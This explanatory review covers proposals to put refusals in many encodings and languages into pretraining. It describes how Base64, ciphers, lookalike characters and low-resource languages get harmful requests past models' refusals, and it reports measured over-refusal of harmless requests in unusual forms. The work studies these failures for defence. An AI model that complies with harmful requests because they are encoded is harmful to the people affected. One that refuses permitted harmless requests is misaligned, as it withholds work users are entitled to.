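# Teaching language models during pretraining to refuse harmful requests in codes, ciphers and low-resource languages

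## Why a model may refuse a request in English and answer it in another form

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for the behaviour its developer wants.

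Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training. A model may still refuse a request in plain English and answer the same request in Base64, in a cipher, in altered spelling or in a language with little text on the internet. One proposed remedy is to put refusals in many encodings and languages into the pretraining corpus, so that a model sees them while it is still learning to read those encodings and languages. Some pretraining corpora already include refusal dialogues, but no known experiment has included refusals in many encodings and then tested the model on encodings outside that set. The argument for the remedy therefore has several separate parts, some much better supported than others.

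### One harmless request in five forms

A form is the surface in which someone writes a request. Here is one question about bread in five of them.

| Form | The request | What a reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | How can I bake bread? | English |
| Base64 | `SG93IGNhbiBJIGJha2UgYnJlYWQ/` | The public table that turns characters back into bytes |
| Letter shift of 13 (ROT13) | Ubj pna V onxr oernq? | That every letter has moved, and how far |
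| Leetspeak | H0w c4n 1 b4k3 br34d? | Which digits resemble which letters |
| Swahili | Ninawezaje kuoka mkate? | Swahili |

Base64 is an encoding, a fixed and public way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse without a key. People use it to send arbitrary data through systems that accept only text. A computer stores each character of the English question as a byte, an eight-bit number. Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group has one of 64 possible values, and the Base64 table assigns a printable character to each value. For example, the word "How" is stored as the bytes 72, 111 and 119. Splitting their bits into groups of six gives 18, 6, 61 and 55, which the table converts to SG93. The whole question grows from 21 characters to 28.

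A letter shift is a cipher, so the reader must know or work out the key, which here is the number 13. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, a second shift of 13 restores the original, and a reader who does not know the key has only 25 shifts to try. Leetspeak is less regular, because the digit 1 stands for an I in the table and often for an L elsewhere, so the reader relies on shape and context.

The procedure for decoding Base64 fits in a paragraph, but there is no comparable rule for translating Swahili into English. The word "ninawezaje", for example, combines "I", a present-tense marker, "can" and "how", and a reader has to know Swahili to translate it. A model therefore has to learn the language from a large amount of Swahili text.

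Models have not always read these forms well. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 letter shifts, telling the models which shift was used and showing them an example. Accuracy was more than negligible only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common. One rule covers all 25, so the models had apparently learned the shifts they had seen often rather than the rule. Models now read at least Base64 well. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a Claude model recovered 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and a GPT and a Gemini model recovered all 87. Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows how much of the skill came from pretraining.

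### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

The usual explanation of this gap comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They observed that pretraining uses a larger and more diverse dataset than safety training, so a model gains many abilities that its safety training never covered. They called the resulting failure mismatched generalization, which occurs when an input is outside the safety training data but within the scope of the pretraining corpus. The model answers because it has the ability to handle the input but its refusals don't generalize to it.

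Wei and colleagues used Base64 as their main example. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not close the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training, and might widen it, since safety training has to cover each new ability. They recommended "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

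The other cause of failure they proposed is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. Such a request can be in ordinary English of a kind the safety data covers thoroughly. The model complies because the wording makes a refusal a poor way to follow instructions or an unlikely way to continue the text. Training the model on refusals in Base64 and Swahili would not obviously prevent this. That training is aimed at mismatched generalization, so it would be unfair to count every successful attack as evidence against it.

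Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the finished models they tested, and they described their confirmation of this diagnosis as indirect. Safety training probably contained little or no Base64, but this was a guess. The guess is easier to check for languages because some safety datasets are public, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still describes the existing ones as heavily English-centric. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same explanation for languages, that a model's ability in them comes from pretraining and later safety tuning does not properly regulate it. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) explicitly classes the language gap as mismatched generalization.

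The term describes where the failure occurs, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that a model which answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and still failed to refuse. These two failures look identical from the outside but could well require different training data.

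### The argument for refusals in many forms

Set out in full, the case for the remedy has five premises. A different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. *Pretraining teaches a model to read many forms.* Comprehension tests on harmless text bear on this, and they are most informative on base models, because a finished assistant may owe part of its skill to post-training.
2. *Safety data covers few of those forms.* The evidence is the datasets themselves, where developers publish them.
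3. *Refusal does not follow the skill by itself.* This needs paired tests, with the same harmful request in English and in another form, limited to forms that the model demonstrably reads. Measurements of the model's internal activations can help to explain the result.
4. *Refusals in enough different forms would teach a rule that does not depend on form.* Only training experiments can show this, and only if they test forms absent from the refusal data.
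5. *The benefit exceeds the cost.* The benefit is fewer harmful answers. Against it stand refusals of harmless requests, any loss of general ability, and the expense of making the data.

If all five hold, developers have good reason to put refusals in many forms into the pretraining corpus.

The most doubtful claim is that varied examples teach a general rule. A model that has seen refusals in Base64, leetspeak and Swahili may have learned to decline harmful requests in any form. It may instead have learned a separate habit for each form, in which case it would answer harmful requests in a new one. Or it may have learned to decline anything in an unusual form, including harmless requests. All three kinds of model could score perfectly on harmful requests in the training forms. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to test harmful requests in a held-out family, meaning a group of related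 encodings or languages that appears nowhere in the refusal data, and harmless requests in unusual forms.

There is some reason to doubt that a model will learn one general rule for refusing. In the 2023 letter-shift result, the model seems to have learned separate habits where one rule would have worked. Wei and colleagues noticed something similar in refusals: Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, refused all the role play they tried but remained vulnerable to other attacks. Neither case involved training on a deliberately wide range of forms, which the proposal relies on, so neither refutes it.

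The argument is also incomplete because its first four premises don't establish when the model should see the refusals. If varied examples teach a rule that ignores form, they might teach it just as well during post-training, which is far easier to repeat when something goes wrong. Wei and colleagues did suggest bringing human values into pretraining, but as an answer to competing objectives. For mismatched generalization, they asked only that safety training extend to broader domains. To support the cost-benefit premise, a model that saw the refusals in pretraining therefore has to be compared with one that saw the same refusals later in training, because outperforming a model that saw no such refusals is not enough.

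### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. A person or another model judges which answers are harmful. Despite the name, there need not be an attacker. Deng and colleagues distinguish the intentional case, in which someone uses a language to get around a refusal, from the unintentional one, in which a person writes in their own language and gets less protection than an English speaker would.

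A low attack success rate can mislead, because a model that cannot read a request will rarely give a harmful answer to it. Wei and colleagues and Yong and colleagues therefore both sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. When a model replies that it does not understand the language, Yong and colleagues count the reply as a refusal because they consider it an implicit safeguard, while Wei and colleagues count a failure to understand as unclear. This choice does not affect the attack success rate, but it changes the refusal rate, and the difference could be large in a language the model barely knows.

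Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate validly measures its own quantity. Studies that count attempts differently can fail the first condition. Yong and colleagues, for instance, report a combined rate for each group of languages, counting a request as a success if any language in the group draws a harmful answer. Suppose each of four languages draws a harmful answer to 20% of requests, independently of the others. The combined rate is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

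Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so both rates should be reported together. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both on finished models, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones built from the same sentence templates. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to about 0.5% or less of the harmful requests in translation, and refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless ones. The over-refusal figure is probably too high, because safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. When they disagreed, it was often because a softened request still seemed harmful to them.

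### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, but studies disagree about how little. Deng et al. and Aziz et al. classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. This share is a stand-in for the language's share of a model's pretraining corpus, since developers seldom publish what the corpus contains.

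Yong and colleagues instead use the six classes of languages from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). That paper counted Wikipedia pages to measure plain text, and catalogued datasets to measure labelled text, which people have annotated for some task. The top class contains seven languages, including English, and the bottom class contains 2,191, or 88% of the total. Yong and colleagues call the lowest three classes low-resource, the next one mid-resource and the top two high-resource.

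The two schemes classify some languages differently. Bengali is low-resource for Deng and colleagues and mid-resource for Yong and colleagues. Hindi and Arabic are high-resource for Yong and colleagues and medium-resource for Aziz and colleagues. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different averages for "low-resource languages" merely because only one includes Bengali. Researchers outside safety also use the term inconsistently. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found limited consensus on the term's meaning. Some papers defined it by the amount of data, and others by the number of speakers or the lack of software tools.

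Broad claims can also rest on very few languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) examined an earlier finding that the internal signal behind refusal carries over between languages, reportedly regardless of their resource level. The earlier work had tested only one truly low-resource language, Yoruba, for which the signal carried over poorly.

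## Measuring whether a model understands an encoded request before scoring its refusal

A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses encoded requests or because it can't understand them. Refusal data can only help when the model understands the request, and a failure to understand protects people only until a more capable model comes out. Evaluators therefore have to find out what the model understood before interpreting its refusals.

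### Comprehension rate and refusal rate

The comprehension rate, C, is the share of requests in a given form that the model demonstrably understands. The refusal rate, R, is the share of those understood requests that it refuses. Suppose that a request the model does not understand never yields a harmful answer, and that an understood request yields one unless the model refuses. Then

attack success rate ≈ C × (1 − R).

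If a model understands 90% of requests in one encoded form (C = 0.9) and refuses 95% of those (R = 0.95), the attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If it understands only 10% of requests in another form and refuses half of those (C = 0.1, R = 0.5), the rate is 5%. The two forms seem about equally safe if judged only by these rates. But if a later model understands 90% of requests in the second form and still refuses half of those, the attack success rate rises to 45%, nine times what it was.

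Both assumptions are approximate. A model that understands only a few words of an encoded request may guess the rest and answer harmfully, which makes the true rate higher than the formula's estimate. A model may also understand a request and try to answer it but produce something useless, which makes the true rate lower.

The formula also implies that the attack success rate can hardly exceed the comprehension rate. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), models properly understood only 2.83% of instructions given as images of text in low-resource languages. A model that never refuses could therefore show an attack success rate of only 2% or 3% on such images.

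Low comprehension also makes R hard to estimate. With 100 test requests and C = 0.1, the model understands only about ten, and only those help estimate R. If it refuses five of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16, and the true R could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.8. With C = 0.9 and R = 0.95, the same 100 requests give a standard error of about 0.02.

Published refusal rates usually differ from R because they divide refusals by all requests, including those the model could not read. If q is the share of unreadable requests that the model refuses anyway, the published figure is C × R + (1 − C) × q, which can reach 100% even when the model understands nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, where they wrote requests in the bold mathematical letters of Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. Mistral-7B,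 a small open model, could decode none of this text and refused every request, harmful or harmless. R is undefined here because the model understood no requests.

### Off-target answers

Evaluators can roughly estimate both rates by labelling off-target answers separately. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for harmful requests in English and several African languages. It labelled each answer as harmful, refused or "deflected", which covers replies that neither help nor decline and usually reflect a failure to understand.

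GPT-3.5's results show why the extra label matters. Its attack success rate was 39.9% in English and 38.1% in the African languages, but refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. If every deflection was a failure to understand and every refusal followed understanding, then comprehension (C) fell from 0.96 to 0.56, and the refusal rate for understood requests (R) fell from 0.59 to 0.32. Under that assumption, the model was much less likely to refuse requests it understood in the African languages, but the attack success rate barely changed because it understood fewer of them.

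Deflection is an imperfect sign that a model hasn't understood a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, a language it surely understands. The labels are also noisy. Akinode and colleagues assigned them with GPT-4.1, which agreed with the majority of native speakers on about 65% of the African-language answers that the speakers checked.

The same data can still test the assumption behind the jump to 45%, that R stays constant as C rises. On one set of Amharic requests, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% and answered 13.1% harmfully, while the later Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4% and answered 18.4% harmfully. R was about 0.74 for Grok-3 and 0.75 for Grok-4.3, so better comprehension accounts for nearly all of the increase in harmful answers. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, deflections in the African languages also fell, by half, but R rose from about 0.72 to 0.90 and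 attack success dropped from 23.5% to 9.3%. The 45% is therefore best read as the result of improving comprehension without improving refusals.

Small models show more clearly how a lack of ability can protect a model from attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 finished models with at most five billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When they translated their harmful questions into six languages, attacks generally succeeded less often in low-resource languages such as Swahili. They warned against taking this for safety, since many of these models officially support only English and probably could not produce coherent Swahili.

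Wang and colleagues inferred this incapacity in Swahili rather than measured it, but their English results make the inference credible. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of harmful questions asked plainly, but to only 1.4% when the attack unfolded over a long conversation. Safety training is unlikely to explain the lower figure, since the model answered more than half of the plain questions. Across the 59 models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at −0.71 with attack success on plain questions and at +0.55 with success under one of the more elaborate attacks. The formula suggests that this is because nearly all the models understand a plain English question, so the abler ones differ mainly in refusing more. Weak models fail to follow elaborate requests, so for those requests ability raises C.

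Handa, Zhang and colleagues similarly reported in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that models better at decoding ciphers were also more vulnerable to harmful requests written in them.

### Decoding and refusal across nine ciphers

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, measured decoding directly. They tested five finished models on nine ways of rewriting text, which they sorted by difficulty:

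- *Easy:* a letter shift of 3, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet, so that A becomes Z), Morse code, and the Bacon cipher (which turns each letter into a pattern of As and Bs).
- *Medium:* the rail fence cipher, which rearranges the letters, and the Vigenère and Playfair ciphers, which substitute letters using a keyword.
- *Hard:* RSA and AES, two modern encryption methods.

For each of the nine methods, they prepared 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful responses, or 2,502 items in all. The prompt listed the methods with one solved example of each. The model had to work out which method had been used and decode the text, but it was not asked to carry out any instruction.

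Maskey and colleagues scored the results in three ways. Exact match requires every character to match the original text. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, allows partial credit for short runs of words in common. The third score is based on how many characters would have to change to match the original. Even gibberish gets about 0.18 on this third score, so an average near 0.06 across all three means that the model recovered nothing.

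On harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 for the letter shift, Atbash and Morse code. GPT-4o did about as well on the shift and Morse code but scored only 0.39 on Atbash. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large never scored above 0.26 on any method. No model scored above 0.12 on the other six methods. Part of this failure was unavoidable, since no one can read AES text encrypted with an unknown random key.

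The safety analysis used the four easy methods and compared how well each model decoded harmless and harmful text. Maskey and colleagues distinguished two dimensions of safety:

- *Instruction refusal* is the score on harmless texts minus the score on harmful instructions. They wanted this difference to be small. Decoding a harmful question only reveals the question, so they counted a refusal to decode it as over-refusal.
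- *Generation safety* is the score on harmless texts minus the score on harmful responses. They wanted this difference to be large, because a model that decodes a harmful response has written it out.

The exact-match scores below are averages over the four methods. No model could read the Bacon cipher, so the practical ceiling is about 0.75.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
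|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The models both over-refused and under-refused. Claude's score fell by 0.25 on harmful instructions, which the study counts as over-refusal, yet it still wrote out many harmful responses. GPT-4o wrote out harmful responses almost as accurately as harmless text, and slightly more accurately for the letter shift (0.95 against 0.90). The tiny differences for Gemini and Mistral tell us nothing about safety, because neither model could decode enough of the text for a refusal to be detectable.

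Dividing by comprehension, C, turns some of these scores into refusal rates. Claude decoded 99% of the harmless letter-shift texts exactly, and 64% of the harmful instructions. If refusals explain the whole shortfall, Claude refused to decode about 1 − 0.64/0.99, or 35%, of the harmful instructions it could read. C has to be measured on harmless text because a refusal to decode harmful text looks the same as an inability to decode it.

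But refusals don't always explain the shortfall. On letter-shift instructions, Claude's exact match and BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.65, as expected if it either decoded a text perfectly or declined. For Atbash they were 0.58 and 0.89, so most of the texts came out right or almost right. Maskey and colleagues interpret such gaps as safety training that suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones. Ordinary decoding errors seem a simpler explanation, especially since the harmless texts came from a different source and may have been easier to restore.

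The study also does not show how often the models would have answered the harmful instructions, and decoding skill only partly indicates this. *All Code, No Thought*, which tested up to ten models on each of 28 ciphers, found that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when a model has to reason in ciphered text.

Maskey and colleagues then added six existing defences to GPT-4o. One filter blocks text to which a small language model assigns low probability. It cut the exact-match score for harmless letter-shift texts from 0.90 to 0.10 and let Morse code through, harmful or not, so it was reacting to the text's appearance. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, made almost no difference when it checked only the encoded input. When it also checked GPT-4o's output, the score for harmful responses fell from 0.47 to 0.12 and the score for harmless texts held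 steady. Asking GPT-4o to judge its own output worked even better, lowering the score for harmful responses to 0.02.

Both output checks also blocked most of the decoded harmful instructions, which Maskey and colleagues criticise as over-refusal. That criticism is debatable, because the checks let the harmless texts through. Maskey and colleagues are more persuasive when they conclude that an input filter has to understand a cipher about as well as the model it protects. This somewhat favours teaching the main model itself to refuse, since that doesn't require a separate filter that can read the cipher.

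### Refusing everything in an unusual form

A high R can still be a bad sign if the model refuses harmless requests in the same cipher just as often. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the "harm gap".

They tested four finished open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Their main encoding replaced letters with lookalike characters. All four models could read it, with decoding scores between 0.88 and 0.98, so failure to understand the requests cannot explain much of the result. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones.

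| Model | Plain English | Lookalike characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 / 0.11 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 / 0.16 | 0.93 / 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.63 |

Under the encoding, Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen kept a harm gap of 0.61. A benchmark of only harmful requests would still rank Llama first, slightly ahead of Qwen. Mistral looked far safer when requests were written in lookalike characters than in plain English, largely because it refused most requests written that way.

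Encoding does not always cause this collapse. When requests were written in the mathematical bold letters that Mistral failed on, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones, while Qwen refused 86% and 9%. These tests usually wrap the encoded text in a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it, and the template itself can cause refusals. When Zhang and colleagues put the same template around ordinary English, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's barely changed. Without this control, an evaluator may blame an encoding for refusals that the template caused.

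Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, which allowed a comparison across stages. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain English and from 0.20 to 0.46 in lookalike characters, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell only from 0.99 to 0.94, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so the usual measure would not have shown the improvement.

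Post-training improved the model's judgement of encoded requests by almost exactly as much as its judgement of plain ones, which is some evidence against a strong version of mismatched generalization. However, the gap between the two never closed, and the evidence comes from one model family and mainly one encoding.

Scoring errors can be as large as the effects under study. Zhang and colleagues listed twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. Their refusal scorer counted replies that only repeated the encoded text as refusals. An exact-match rule scored nearly perfect decodings as failures, which understated C. Their automatic judge of harmful answers flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain requests, so they reported no attack success rates. Decoding scores on harmful and harmless text differed by at most 0.02 in fifteen of sixteen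 comparisons, which supports using harmless text to estimate C.

### Whether decoding skill follows frequency in pretraining text

If C depends on how often a cipher appears in the pretraining corpus, developers could count those appearances to predict which ciphers need refusal data. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the methods that occur in pretraining text, but they did not count the methods in any corpus. Their example of a simple but rare method that models fail to decode is the Bacon cipher. It also turns a text into almost eight times as many tokens (the chunks in which a model reads), so length could explain the failure just as well as rarity.

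Letter shifts provide a cleaner test because the harder shifts are not always the rarer ones, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. Moving each letter by 13 places takes more steps than moving it by two, but a shift of 13 is common online, where forum users hide puzzle solutions and spoilers with it. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear in tutorials on codes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, which measured frequency in C4, a public collection of web text, GPT-4's accuracy was at least 0.50 on each of these three shifts and below 0.03 on the rest. If difficulty had been the deciding factor, GPT-4 should have decoded a shift of 2 more accurately than a shift of 13.

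That is good evidence that frequency mattered for GPT-4, but C4 is a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished training corpus, which may contain a different mix of documents. GPT-4 was also a finished model rather than a base model, and none of these studies varied how often a cipher appears in a corpus and then measured what the resulting base model could read.

Base64 is widespread on the web, but none of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested could read it. Much larger models read it almost perfectly, so the ability to read an encoding evidently depends on the model's size or some other aspect of training, as well as on how common the encoding is.

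Newer models need less prior exposure to a code to understand it. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested this on harmless tasks by replacing words using an invented code that the model had to infer from examples. Across four datasets, six models performed slightly but consistently better when the code was reversible, so they were recovering some of the original meaning. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer frontier models can learn an unfamiliar letter cipher from the prompt alone, whereas older models produced only gibberish. The newer models' refusals also weakened when they used the cipher.

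There are 26! ways to rearrange the English alphabet, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so no corpus could include refusals in all of them. Counting ciphers in pretraining text can suggest which ones a model is likely to read well, but for recent models it cannot show which ones the model will fail to read. Evaluators have to measure C again for each model, using the same explanation of the cipher that will accompany the harmful requests.

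Refusal data may itself raise C, because a document that pairs an encoded request with a reasoned refusal also gives the model some practice in reading the encoding. Suppose such training raised C from 0.1 to 0.6 and R from 0.5 to 0.9. The model would refuse far more of the requests it understood, but attack success would rise from 5% to 6%. An experimenter who reported only attack success would conclude that the training had done slight harm. Measuring C before and after training, on harmless text in every form the test includes, would prevent that mistake.

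## How refusal weakens across languages, and where inside the model it fails

Researchers have measured refusal in far more languages than ciphers, and for languages they have also looked inside models to find where refusal fails. They have studied only finished models, so the results are indirect evidence about pretraining. The models' safety training was probably uneven across languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it covers only a few high-resource languages.

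### Refusal rates by language

In 2023, Deng and colleagues made some of the earliest measurements of refusal across languages, testing ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 harmful requests into 30 languages, ten at each resource level. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time in the high-resource languages and 55% of the time in the low-resource ones. These rates are unusually high because the pilot used requests designed to get past safeguards.

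The main test used MultiJail, a new set of 315 requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. ChatGPT answered unsafely 0.6% of the time in English, and 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9% in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Adding an English jailbreak instruction to the requests raised the unsafe rates sharply, and resource level then mattered much less. We would expect this if the instruction creates competing objectives, which affect refusal in English too.

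In a larger comparison in 2026, Aziz and colleagues tested three open models in 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They used 572 harmful requests in each language, plus 500 harmless ones as a control. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Each cell of the table below gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones.

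| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |

Most of the fall comes between the medium- and low-resource groups, where refusals of harmful requests drop sharply and refusals of harmless ones rise slightly. Both changes narrow the harm gap.

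Refusal rates vary widely around the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had nothing to do with harm. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful requests, which would look much safer on its own, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones in Swahili, close to its rates in English. Refusal can also be weak in a high-resource language. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, compared with 75.2% in Greek, a medium-resource language.

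The exact percentages also depend on the judge. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already tested these three models on PolyRefuse, a dataset they built by machine-translating harmful requests from three English safety benchmarks and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset into 13 languages. They translated the models' answers into English and scored them with a safety classifier, whereas Aziz and colleagues, who later extended PolyRefuse, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

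In English, the two studies' refusal rates differ by less than six percentage points for every model. In Yoruba, Qwen's rate is 26.0% in the earlier study and 43.5% in the later one, and Gemma's is 43.4% and 66.6%. Llama's rate in Korean is instead higher in the earlier study, at 70.8% against 50.5%. Comparisons between individual languages therefore need some caution, but the difference between English and Yoruba appears with both judges and is far too large to be an artefact of scoring.

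### Translation and comprehension

Machine translation could explain part of the gap if it garbles the requests or makes them less obviously harmful, but it can't explain all of it, because Deng and colleagues found the same pattern with native translators. Newer benchmarks also rely less on machine translation. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, all of which a native speaker had verified. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) pairs English requests with versions in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and describes the same failure of English refusals to carry over to other languages.

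Neither PolyRefuse study measured comprehension (C), so some answers counted as compliance may be useless. Aziz and colleagues did give the models a translated general-knowledge exam in four of the six low-resource languages. The models scored 23% to 35% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Taken at face value, these scores suggest the models could barely use those languages.

But Gemma scored only 28.9% on the Swahili exam, though it could hardly have sorted harmful requests from harmless ones so well without understanding much of them. The exam is therefore a poor measure of C, perhaps because recognizing a harmful request takes less knowledge than answering an exam question. A failure to understand remains a serious possibility for Qwen in Amharic, where the exam score and the harm gap are both near the floor.

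### The harmfulness direction

To find out why a model fails to refuse, researchers need its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Developers of commercial models don't release these, so the evidence comes from open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents a request as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Aziz and colleagues take the activation at the last token of the request, h(x). They average it over many harmful requests to get μ_H and over many harmless ones to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the normalized difference between these averages:

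v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The double bars mean length, so v itself has length 1. A request's harmfulness score is its projection onto this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

As a made-up example with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3) and its length is 5, so v is (0.8, −0.6). The harmful average scores 3.4 and the harmless average scores −1.6. A new request with the activation (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0, which is closer to the harmful average's score.

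A score may separate harmful from harmless requests without reflecting anything the model uses to refuse. To test for cause, researchers change activations along the direction and check whether refusals change. Wang and colleagues computed a direction from English requests alone and found that changing activations along it affected refusals in the other languages, in many cases almost completely. Raising the score made the models refuse more. Gemma's compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

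Wang and colleagues' refusal direction and Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction are constructed in nearly the same way, from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The different names therefore don't mean that the two studies found different things inside the model. The main differences in method are that Wang and colleagues first drop harmful requests that the model is not inclined to refuse, and that they start from a single language, while Aziz and colleagues combine ten high-resource languages.

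### Poor separation or a low score

Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions computed separately in different languages were roughly parallel, so the same internal signal seems to drive refusal in all of them. They traced the remaining failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests. In English, the activations for these requests formed distinct clusters, but in other languages the clusters lay closer together, and the harmful requests that the models answered fell between them.

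The silhouette score measures how well the two kinds of request separate into clusters. For each request, a is its average distance from requests of the same kind, and b is its average distance from requests of the other kind. The request's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average across all requests. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba.

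However, these silhouette scores do not reliably predict refusal. Yoruba had the highest score of the four non-English languages, 0.32 against 0.22 for German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. This may be because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the Yoruba requests formed compact clusters that were still poorly separated.

Aziz and colleagues disagree about the cause. They scored requests in every language along the direction derived from high-resource languages, then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource results. Some languages had a high AUC but a refusal rate below 25%, which means the model answered harmful requests even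 though the information that they were harmful was present.

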